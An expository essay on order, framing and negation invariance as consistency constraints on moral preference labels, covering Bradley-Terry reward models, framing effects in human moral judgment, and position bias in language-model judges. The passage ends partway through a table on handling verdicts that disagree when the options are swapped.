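# Order, framing and negation invariance as consistency constraints on moral preference labels and reward models

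## What order, framing and negation invariance ask of a moral label

Order, framing and negation invariance are three requirements on comparative judgments. Suppose someone judges one action morally better than another. Order invariance requires the verdict to stay the same if the two actions trade places in the question. Framing invariance requires it to stay the same if the case is reworded without changing its morally relevant facts. Negation invariance requires the person to name the other action if asked which is worse. These requirements matter in practice because AI developers train language models partly on such comparisons, and the people and programs that supply the comparisons often violate the requirements.

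### From a comparison to a score

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request an annotator judged better. The annotator may be a person or another language model. Lambert gives the usual reasons for collecting such labels in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback. People can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, and developers use comparisons when there is no right answer to check against. Annotators sometimes grade the difference on a scale, with or without a middle point for ties, but almost everyone reduces the grades to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer before training.

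Moral labels are made in several ways. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, annotators look at two driving sequences and mark the one with the more ethically appropriate actions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) builds pairs from separate verdicts in ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios in which excuses are already labelled reasonable or unreasonable. A reasonable excuse becomes "chosen" and an unreasonable one from the same scenario becomes "rejected", so no one has to compare the two. Language models also produce labels. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a written statement of Claude's intended values to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

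Preference labels cover only the pairs of answers that somebody compared. To score new answers, developers train a reward model on the labels. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, and it takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Developers then use these scores to train another model, which writes answers for the reward model to score. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

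The usual link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that suits any contest between pairs, sports matches included:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same request, with scores r(a) and r(b), and P(a beats b) is the probability that an annotator picks a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and large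 when it scores far below.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The bias may depend on the request, the answer and the annotator, but it has no term for the answer's position.

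So the scores must absorb any position effect in the labels. Suppose an annotator always picks whichever answer comes first, and answer a comes before answer b in three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting gap between their scores is then ln 3, about 1.1, and the reward model puts the chance that a beats b at 75%, although the annotator had no opinion of either answer. If the two orders appear equally often, the gap is zero, and the same position bias looks like indifference.

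Unlike a reward model of this kind, a pairwise judge, which may be a person or a language model, sees both options together and chooses one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise model as a function from a request and one answer to a number, and a pairwise model as a function from a request and two answers to the better answer. The Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs but scores one answer at a time in use, as *PaTaRM* (2025) explains. Once trained, it cannot break order invariance, because neither answer comes first. Exchanging a and b only changes the sign of the gap between their scores, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. A pairwise judge has to read one option before the other, so order can affect a decision directly or affect the labels used to train a reward model.

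Average accuracy can hide order dependence. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, points out that when evaluators average a judge's accuracy over both orders, a pair on which the judge's choice changes with the order counts as half right. A judge can therefore score 75% by being right about three quarters of the pairs in both orders, or by being right about half of them in both orders and choosing by position on the rest.

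### The doctor's three options

A doctor treating a teenager learns something the parents would want to know. The teenager asks the doctor not to tell them. The doctor can tell the parents anyway (T), keep the confidence (K), or persuade the teenager to tell them (P).

Write F(x; a, b) for the option that a judge names when the question is "Which is more acceptable?", where x is the description of the case and a stands before b. Write G(x; a, b) for the answer to "Which is less acceptable?" Both return the option itself, T or K, and not its place in the list. The requirements are then:

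- Order invariance: F(x; T, K) = F(x; K, T), and likewise for G. The same option wins whichever comes first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, call this commutativity.
- Framing invariance: F(x; T, K) = F(x′; T, K) whenever x′ rewords x without changing a morally relevant fact. The same goes for G, and for rewordings of the options.
- Negation invariance: G(x; T, K) ≠ F(x; T, K). If telling the parents is the more acceptable option, keeping the confidence has to be the less acceptable one.

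Order invariance is the easiest of the three constraints to justify, because it assumes only that the order in which the options are listed is not part of the doctor's situation, which is hard to deny. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) also distinguish order from content. They leave open whether a model may rank loyalty or care differently when the severity of the violations changes, since that changes the content, but they see no such justification for a ranking that changes because the options were swapped.

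Framing invariance assumes more, because someone must first decide which facts are morally relevant, which is itself a moral judgment. "A patient aged fifteen" and "a fifteen-year-old patient" describe the same case, while adding that the patient is suicidal makes it a new one. But suppose that instead of telling the parents, the doctor leaves the file where they will certainly read it. If the consequences are identical, a utilitarian may call this a rewording. Someone who thinks that actively breaking a promise is worse than letting a secret come out will call it a different act, so treating the two as equivalent in a consistency check means rejecting that person's view.

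Negation invariance depends on the assumption that "less acceptable" is the exact converse of "more acceptable", which is safe for these two comparatives but not for every negated moral question. Dataset builders already rely on this assumption. Annotators for *Scruples* (2020), a corpus of everyday ethical judgments, marked which of two actions was less ethical. In one pair, all five picked "not escorting my sister home" over "getting upset with customer service". The training data for Delphi, a moral question-answering model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), reverse such labels, treating the unmarked action as the more morally acceptable one. If people answer the two questions differently, some of the reversed labels will not match the answers people would give if asked which action was more acceptable.

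With option P included, the judge's preferences should also be transitive. A judge could satisfy all three equations on every pair and still rank T above K, K above P and P above T. Transitivity, the main subject of Wasson and colleagues' tests, rules out such cycles. A reward model that gives each option a single number cannot produce a cycle, because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

### The older principle behind them

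Invariance was a principle of rational choice theory, the study of how an ideal decision maker would choose, long before it was applied to language models. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks four substantive principles of the standard theory by how hard they are to reject. Many theorists had given up cancellation, the rule that outcomes common to both options should not count, and some had given up transitivity. According to the paper, everyone accepted invariance, the rule that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Theorists tend to assume this rule without stating it because it is so basic. A theory that describes options only by their outcomes and probabilities cannot represent how they were phrased, much as the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for position.

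People still break the principle. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of a hundred would survive, and others read the equivalent numbers of deaths. In the survival version, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

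Tversky and Kahneman's test of sameness is also useful for moral cases. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection. Descriptions that differ only in order or in the direction of the question easily pass this test. The doctor's file shows that reflective people may disagree about whether two framings describe the same problem.

### Sixteen ways to answer four questions

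The T-K pair gives four questions: two orders, and in each order a request for the more acceptable and for the less acceptable option. If the judge must name T or K each time, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of answers. These are five of them:

| Judge | More acceptable, T first | More acceptable, K first | Less acceptable, T first | Less acceptable, K first | Order invariance | Negation invariance |
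|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours telling the parents | T | T | K | K | holds | holds |
| Favours keeping the confidence | K | K | T | T | holds | holds |
| Always names the first option | T | K | T | K | fails | fails |
| Thinks better of whatever comes first | T | K | K | T | fails | holds |
| Overlooks the word "less" | T | T | T | T | holds | fails |

Only the top two patterns are coherent, one for each possible answer to the first question, because that answer and the requirements together fix the other three. A judge who tosses a fair coin for every question will give a coherent pattern 2 times in 16. Four patterns satisfy order invariance throughout and four satisfy negation invariance throughout, but only the two coherent patterns satisfy both, which is a good reason to run both checks. For example, a judge who always prefers the option presented first is consistent within each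 order, so they would pass the negation check despite failing the order check.

Adding a reworded version of the case doubles the number of questions to eight. There are now 256 possible patterns of answers but still only 2 coherent ones, so someone who answers by coin toss passes one time in 128.

However, a judge can fail the check without being biased. A judge who gives the answer that fits K 90% of the time, independently on each question, will give four consistent answers with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%. This judge fails about a third of the time even though order and wording have no effect on the answers. The judge would also give different answers to the same question, asked twice, 18% of the time. This 18% is the noise floor, and a flip rate (the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change that should not matter) means little unless it is compared with that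 floor.

If "equally acceptable" is a permitted answer, there are 81 patterns, of which 3 are coherent. The third is a tie on all four questions. If ties are forbidden, a judge who finds T and K exactly equal still has to pick one. Always naming the first option would be a harmless way to do this, but it fails both checks.

### Checking verdicts without an answer key

Unlike a spelling test, the doctor's case has no answer key. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that one is hard to write because annotators disagree, and moral norms differ between societies and shift over time. Consistency checks don't need an answer key because they compare a judge's answers with one another. For instance, the labelling method that Alizadeh and colleagues test doesn't allow a dataset to hold both "A better than B" and "B better than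 A". Anyone can apply this rule without knowing which is true.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If some inputs stand in a relation P, the right answers to them must stand in a relation Q, whatever those answers are. A model whose answers break Q is wrong on at least one of the inputs, though the check doesn't identify which. The simplest case is invariance, where equivalent inputs must get equivalent answers. They apply it to chess engines that play far better than any human. Rotating a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so if the engine's evaluation changes sharply, even a novice can tell it has made a mistake.

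Chess positions have a true value, though, and Fluri and colleagues assume that a ground truth exists even where nobody knows it. Some people deny that moral questions have one, or hold that T and K are both permissible and neither is better. The argument still seems mostly to hold. A doctor who finds both options permissible may choose T on Monday and K on Tuesday without error. But it is an error for the dataset to record those choices as "T is better than K" and "K is better than T", because the two labels cannot both accurately report one moral view.

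*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) finds a demand for consistency in all three main schools of ethics: duty-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone alike, consequentialism a stable ordering of outcomes, and virtue ethics integrity of character. The schools agree that equivalent cases deserve equivalent verdicts, though they disagree about which cases are equivalent, as with the doctor's file.

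Wasson and colleagues call coherent structure necessary but not sufficient for moral competence, since a process with no moral content can produce it. For example, a judge who always favours the option with fewer words would pass every order and negation check, though rewording the options might expose the bias. Rewording would not expose a judge who understands each case perfectly and always prefers the worse option, because the equations still hold when T and K are swapped throughout. If keeping the confidence is right, the judge in the top row of the table is perfectly consistent and wrong all four times. Distinguishing that judge from the one in the row below requires at least one verdict from outside the checks, on a case where somebody already has good reason to think one option is worse.

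## Order and framing effects in human moral judgment

People break these constraints too, and much of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. One person dies to save five in both cases, but people generally find Push worse. Their verdict on Switch depends partly on whether they have just judged Push.

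Philosophers who rely on judgments about such cases can reply that trained philosophers' judgments are not fickle, even if laypeople's are. This reply is known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) notes that it is fairly easy to test, because researchers can give philosophers the same cases that caused trouble for laypeople. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have done this twice.

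### Philosophers and the trolley

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside academia. Participants judged pairs of cases in varying order, and all three groups showed order effects of similar size. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that overall, 70% of participants in that study rated the two trolley cases as equally good or bad when the Push-type case came first, but only 54% did when the Switch-type case came first.

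The direction of an order effect is hard to predict. When philosophers considered failing to give someone oxygen before taking someone's oxygen, 29% rated the two as equivalent, compared with 17% in the reverse order. In a similar pair about a life vest, 25% rated the two as equivalent when the failure to help came first, compared with 38% when it came second. Subtracting a fixed amount for order would therefore not correct such ratings.

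At the end, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse, and this is the standard explanation of why Push is wrong and Switch is not. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that the order determined some philosophers' verdicts, and they then chose a principle to fit. If annotators do the same, asking them for written reasons won't reveal the bias.

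The philosophers might have rushed, or had no settled view to begin with. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested these explanations on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). For half of them the other case was Push, and for the rest it was Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. These are the average ratings for both groups together:

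| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so Switch went from mildly good when it came first to very slightly bad when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when Push came first.

Half the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds after reading it before they could answer. They took about twice as long as the other participants and gave the two cases the same rating less often (39% against 54%). So reflection changed people's judgments, but there was no sign that it reduced the order effect.

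Order effects were also no smaller among the philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (about three-quarters), said they had held a stable opinion on them beforehand (40%), or called themselves experts (20%). Among professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the two cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that specialising increases the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the overall result surprising. They still suspect that the leading authorities on the trolley problem would resist the effect, but say they have yet to find a level of expertise that reduces it.

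An order effect isn't always a mistake, because judging one case can teach someone something about the next, though ethicists probably have little to learn from one more trolley case. The question about double effect is less open to this objection, since everyone had seen both cases before answering it. But the earlier result on that question did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. The questionnaire had changed in several ways, and too few philosophers took the version closest to the original for a proper comparison. The effect on case ratings is therefore better established than the effect on principles.

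### Lives saved and lives lost

The 2015 participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 for certain, while program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The other version describes the same programs by how many people will die. In the original 1981 experiment, 72% favoured the certain option when the programs were described by lives saved and 22% when they were described by deaths (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*).

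Philosophers were no less susceptible to framing than other academics. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of people dying and 32% when they were described in terms of people being saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and 13% claimed expertise in them, but neither of these subgroups was less affected.

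Participants then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, about a nuclear accident if the first had been about a disease. Their choices were closer to those of people who had started with the other wording, as if the first answer had anchored the second.

Some researchers deny that the two wordings are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" at least 600, in which case it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence on both problems, and that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact. They accept that some other rational explanation may exist. Framing invariance therefore applies to labels only if annotators take the same facts from both wordings, and the person who wrote the wordings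 may be badly placed to judge whether they do.

### Why Push changes Switch

In the table above, order shifted ratings of Switch by a full point and ratings of Push by less than a third of a point. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) notes the same asymmetry in earlier studies. In one of them, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable if they judged it first, and 78% did if they judged it after the pushing case. Acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

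Wiegmann and colleagues put three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from the one before. Fifty people, half starting from Push and half from Switch, rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in each story should act. The average rating for Push was 2.16 in both orders. The average for Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share who disagreed with diverting the train rose from 32% to 68%.

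Of the 20 people who saw Push first and rejected it, only three later approved of Switch. Of the 17 who saw Switch first and approved of it, 11 later disapproved of Push. Demaree-Cotton notes that the size of the effect is uncertain, with 25 people in each order. The larger 2015 study suggests that order can have some effect on judgments of Push too.

Wiegmann and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which their experiment could test. One is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who rejects Push may think "you must not kill an innocent person", a principle that also rules out the action in every later case. Someone who approves of Switch may not look for a principle, and so has none to apply to later cases. The other explanation is that pushing a person to their death provokes a strong emotional reaction, which keeps judgments of Push stable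 and affects later judgments, while Switch provokes no such reaction. Both explanations could work together if people apply a principle to later cases only when an emotion supports it.

Schwitzgebel, replying to a reader's comment, suspects that order effects arise partly from people's desire to be consistent. This is a problem for anyone who wants consistent labels, because an annotator who tries hard to treat similar cases alike may extend the first verdict of the day to the rest. The labels would then agree with one another but would have been different if the day had started with another case.

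### How many verdicts survive

Demaree-Cotton argues that results like these do not make moral intuitions unreliable. Framing makes a judgment unreliable only if another frame would quite likely have reversed it, so showing that an effect exists isn't enough. Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood from the gap studies report between groups. If 90% call an act right in one frame and 20% in another, the verdict depends on the frame for 70% of people. Across 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, the average gap was 20 percentage points, so about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same in the other frame.

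Ordinary moral judgments may also be more stable than the ones studied in these experiments. Experimenters use dilemmas, where the right answer is hard to see and people's attitudes are probably weak. Research outside ethics finds that framing has less influence, or none, when attitudes are strong. For example, we wouldn't expect a change of wording to make people approve of torturing a child.

McDonald and colleagues reviewed only the "lives saved" versus "lives lost" type of framing, in 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average difference between groups who saw different wordings was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. The effect did not differ significantly between students and non-students, or between cases with and without lives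 at stake.

If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided and the strength of people's leanings follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 moves the share of yes answers by about 20 percentage points, and an effect of 0.22 moves it by about 9. The uncorrected figure therefore matches Demaree-Cotton's average, although the two reviews cover different experiments. The reviews differ mainly in how they interpret an effect of this size.

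McDonald and colleagues seem right to object that a gap between two groups isn't the probability that a frame decides a given person's judgment. In the 2015 study, 24% of people rated Push and Switch alike in one order and 45% in the other. At least 21% of people would therefore answer differently in the two orders, but the figure could be as high as 69% if no one rates the cases alike in both. So 80% is the most stability that Demaree-Cotton's data allow rather than a central estimate. Only a study that shows both frames to the same people can narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran such a study on four types of framing (*Moral framing effects within subjects*, 2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

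Order and framing can also change people's confidence in a verdict without changing the verdict itself. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem in itself, even if the content of intuitions is fairly stable. Recording the change requires a graded label, because a label with only "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't show the strength of a judgment.

People's judgments about what counts for or against an act may be less susceptible to framing than their verdicts on the act itself. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked 199 people whether a bystander's death counts against an act that saves five lives, and whether saving the five counts in its favour. Replacing "Abigail" with "you" as the person acting made no detectable difference to the answers. But about a quarter did not agree that causing a death counts against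 an act, which raises doubts about how they understood the question.

### From successive cases to pairs of options

None of these experiments tests order invariance for a preference label, which means that the label stays the same when the two options swap places. In the trolley studies, people judge one action at a time, and the studies vary which case they judged before it. The disease problem offers two options, but the certain one is program A in both wordings, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the shift, and the experiment doesn't measure that habit. Position bias in the people who label preference data therefore has to be measured separately, not inferred from the trolley percentages.

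Conjoint experiments in survey research are closer to labelling. People choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates, that differ in several respects. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent studies and found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random noise. This suggests that human choices between pairs can have a high baseline level of noise, although these choices were not moral verdicts and random noise is different from position bias.

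Position bias is easy to miss when annotators often contradict themselves even with the order fixed. Suppose a doctor can tell a teenager's parents or keep the confidence (K), and an annotator picks K 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. If the answers are independent, an annotator asked twice in the same order gives conflicting answers 18% of the time with K first and 42% with K second, or 30% on average. Asked once in each order, the annotator gives conflicting answers 34% of the time. The 20-point position effect raises the flip rate by only 4 points because the increase is the square of the effect (0.2² = 0.04). Comparing how often the annotator picks K in each position is more informative.

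The usual precaution is to randomise which option comes first. Suppose an annotator who believes K is better decides on the merits 80% of the time and otherwise picks the first option. Then 20% of the labels will wrongly favour T if K always comes second, and none will if K always comes first. With random order, 10% will, and an annotator who believes T is better will also be wrong 10% of the time, so the errors no longer favour either option. But each label still has a 10% chance of recording the opposite of what the annotator believes, and there is no way to tell from a label whether it is wrong. Combining several annotators' votes on the same pair would usually correct the error, but this isn't possible when each pair has only one label.

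Randomising the options also doesn't remove the effects of wording or earlier cases. If every annotator reads the version about deaths, the labels will all lean towards the gamble, and collecting more of them will only measure that lean more precisely. Developers can vary the wording and shuffle the cases, but averaging over the variations doesn't recover an unbiased verdict. In the 2015 study, participants' average rating of Switch across both orders was 3.7, between the 3.2 they gave it when it came first and the 4.2 they gave it after a harsher case.

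## Position bias in pairwise comparisons and how swapping corrects it

Randomising the order of the options spreads position errors evenly but leaves them in the labels. Developers can do better when the annotator is a language model, because they can ask for the same comparison twice, swapping the options the second time, and the model won't remember its earlier answer. Together, the two verdicts provide information about both the options and the position bias.

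### Adding position to the formula

The standard way to describe position bias is to add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula. It is easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the judge picks an option divided by the chance that it picks the other one. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Let g be the gap between T (telling the parents) and K (keeping the confidence), positive if the judge thinks T is better, and let β be the position bias:

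log-odds of T when T comes first = g + β

log-odds of T when T comes second = g − β

A positive β means a bias towards the option shown first, and a negative β means a bias towards the second. Statisticians have used terms like this since the 1970s, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits one to each of 21 language-model judges.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 in favour of T and β is 0.8. When T comes first, its log-odds are 1.3, so it wins with probability 0.79. When T comes second, its log-odds are −0.3, so it wins with probability 0.43. The judge is therefore more likely to pick T in the first order and K in the second, even though the gap is the same in both.

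Averaging the two log-odds gives (1.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0.5, which is the true gap and corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Half the difference between them is the bias, 0.8. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.61, which corresponds to a gap of 0.43. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities always understates a preference when there is any position bias, though it never changes which option is ahead. The loss is trivial here, but with a bias of 4.7, about the largest estimate reported below, the average probability would be 0.505, and the same gap of 0.5 would appear to be only 0.02.

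Judgments in only one order can't separate the gap from the bias. Log-odds of 1.3 with T first could come from a gap of 0.5 and a bias of 0.8, a gap of 1.3 and no bias, or a gap of −0.2 (a slight preference for K) and a bias of 1.5. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a version of the model that also allows ties, and show that judging the same pair in both orders separates the two.

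### Why close cases flip

The most likely verdict is the same in both orders only if the gap g is larger than the bias β, so that g + β and g − β have the same sign. With β = 0.8, the most likely verdict changes with the order whenever an unbiased judge would pick the better option less than 69% of the time.

This is the whole story for a judge that always gives its most likely answer. If the judge's answers vary at random, with the probabilities the formula gives, some will differ between the two orders by chance. These are the rates for β = 0.8:

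| Gap in favour of T | T wins when first | T wins when second | Flip rate after a swap | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 43% | 54% | 41% |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 46% | 37% |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 5% | 5% |

The noise floor here is averaged over the two orders. Both columns rise as the gap shrinks. Close cases therefore flip more because of both noise and position bias, so a high flip rate on them doesn't by itself show position bias. The excess over the floor is the square of the difference between the winning probabilities in the two orders, as it was for human annotators.

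The gap between the options in a hard moral dilemma is probably small, since there is a strong case for each. A judge with a moderate position bias could therefore give the same answer in either order on whether to torture a child, but still decide the doctor's case by the order of the options. However, most of the direct evidence comes from ordinary chatbot answers rather than moral dilemmas.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called SAGE to measure how consistent judges are when the order of the answers is swapped. The judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each of 650 questions in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy version, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. From the easy version to the hard one, the share of pairs with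 inconsistent verdicts rose from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, from 14% to 44% for GPT-5 Chat, and from 22% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the safety questions, which are probably the closest to moral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 10% to 27%.

For people the figures were 15% and 33%, from 20 graduate students who compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that they couldn't remember their earlier answers. The human figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people and are a poor measure of how often one person would change their mind.

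### Separating order from noise

To show position bias in their data, Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Verdicts were inconsistent on 76.2% of the pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These numbers are upper limits on the effect of order, because they count every mismatch, including random changes and cases where the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

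Repeating the whole test ten times with two of the judges hardly changed the overall inconsistency rate. This shows that the rate is reproducible, but not that order causes the inconsistency. A judge that chose at random in every comparison would also have a steady inconsistency rate, of about 50%.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the noise floor by running each comparison ten times with four judges at temperature 0. The verdicts still changed between runs, although a model at this setting should always choose the most likely word. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate reached nearly 10% in one of the tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the noisiest judge. The changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Among those where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied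 at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Ayyagari also ran a small test with the answers swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a noise floor of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the overall winner was the same in both. This is good evidence that order doesn't cause the noise, but weaker evidence against position bias, because one set of answers came from a clearly stronger model, and the overall winner can stay the same even if many individual verdicts flip. Ayyagari acknowledges that close pairs might behave differently.

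Noise is higher at ordinary temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The chance that two runs disagree could be nearly twice that. But Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some of the variation is position bias rather than noise. Only two of the 29 tasks concerned ethics.

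Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the verdict from all 50 runs with 95% reliability. Repetition reduces noise, but it makes position bias worse if the order never changes. In the T-K example, a judge that sees K first picks K 57% of the time. K will win a majority of 11 such verdicts 69% of the time, and with enough repetitions it will nearly always win, even though the judge prefers T. Half the repetitions should therefore use the other order.

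### Estimates for individual judges

Position bias can be detected without repeating any question by comparing how often a judge picks the first-listed option in both orders with how often it picks the second-listed option in both orders. Noise alone should make these frequencies about equal. Under the formula above, the ratio of the first to the second is e^(2β), whatever the gap. In the T-K example the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.09, so the ratio is about 5, or e^1.6, which again gives β = 0.8.

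Zhang and colleagues report these counts for three judges that compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders at a temperature of 0. They also estimate each judge's bias with a fuller model that includes ties and labels from eight human raters. Their bias term counts twice in the log-odds, so the last column doubles their estimates of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35:

| Judge | First summary both times | Second summary both times | β from these counts | β fitted by Zhang and colleagues |
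|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

The two methods agree well except for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the simple method's estimate depends on a single pair. All three judges lean towards the second summary, though the fitted range for DeepSeek V4 Flash includes zero. Taken literally, a bias of 4.7 would outweigh a preference that an unbiased judge would express 99% of the time.

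I wouldn't take that number literally.

When Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated judge a bias of 2.0 on their scale, their method estimated it at 1.40. Their ranking of the three judges by bias is therefore more trustworthy than the exact estimates.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's repeated runs. A judge can be steady and still be biased by order, since one that always picked the second answer would have a noise floor of zero. A low noise floor is therefore not evidence that a judge ignores order, and Ayyagari's main experiment never varied the order.

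The direction of the bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini leaned heavily towards the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' data, but Yagubyan found that it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 tasks. A bias estimated on summaries may therefore not predict the same judge's bias on moral cases. In a larger sample of over 410,000 verdicts on three sets of chatbot answers, Cai and colleagues found that position bias also varied widely in size and differed in direction among 21 judges.

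*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is more reassuring, concluding that position bias is now negligible. When five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, compared 50 pairs of identical answers, the shares favouring the first and the second position differed by at most 4 percentage points. But the judges could declare a tie, and identical answers are the easiest tie to recognise. The test is therefore weak evidence about answers that differ but are similar in quality, where the formula predicts trouble.

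### What to do when the two orders disagree

Developers can build a reward model that never sees an order, or reward a judge during training for agreeing with itself. If they already have a biased judge's verdicts, they have to decide what to record when the two orders disagree. The choice affects what a reward model learns. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs just like T and K, with a gap of 0.5, a bias of 0.8 and one verdict in each order:

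| Treatment | Share of pairs kept | Support for T in the labels | Gap a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs that disagree | 46% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Call them ties, worth half a win each | 100% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Average the probabilities | 100% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Average the log-odds | 100% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Fit β together with the scores | 100% | 62% | 0.5 |

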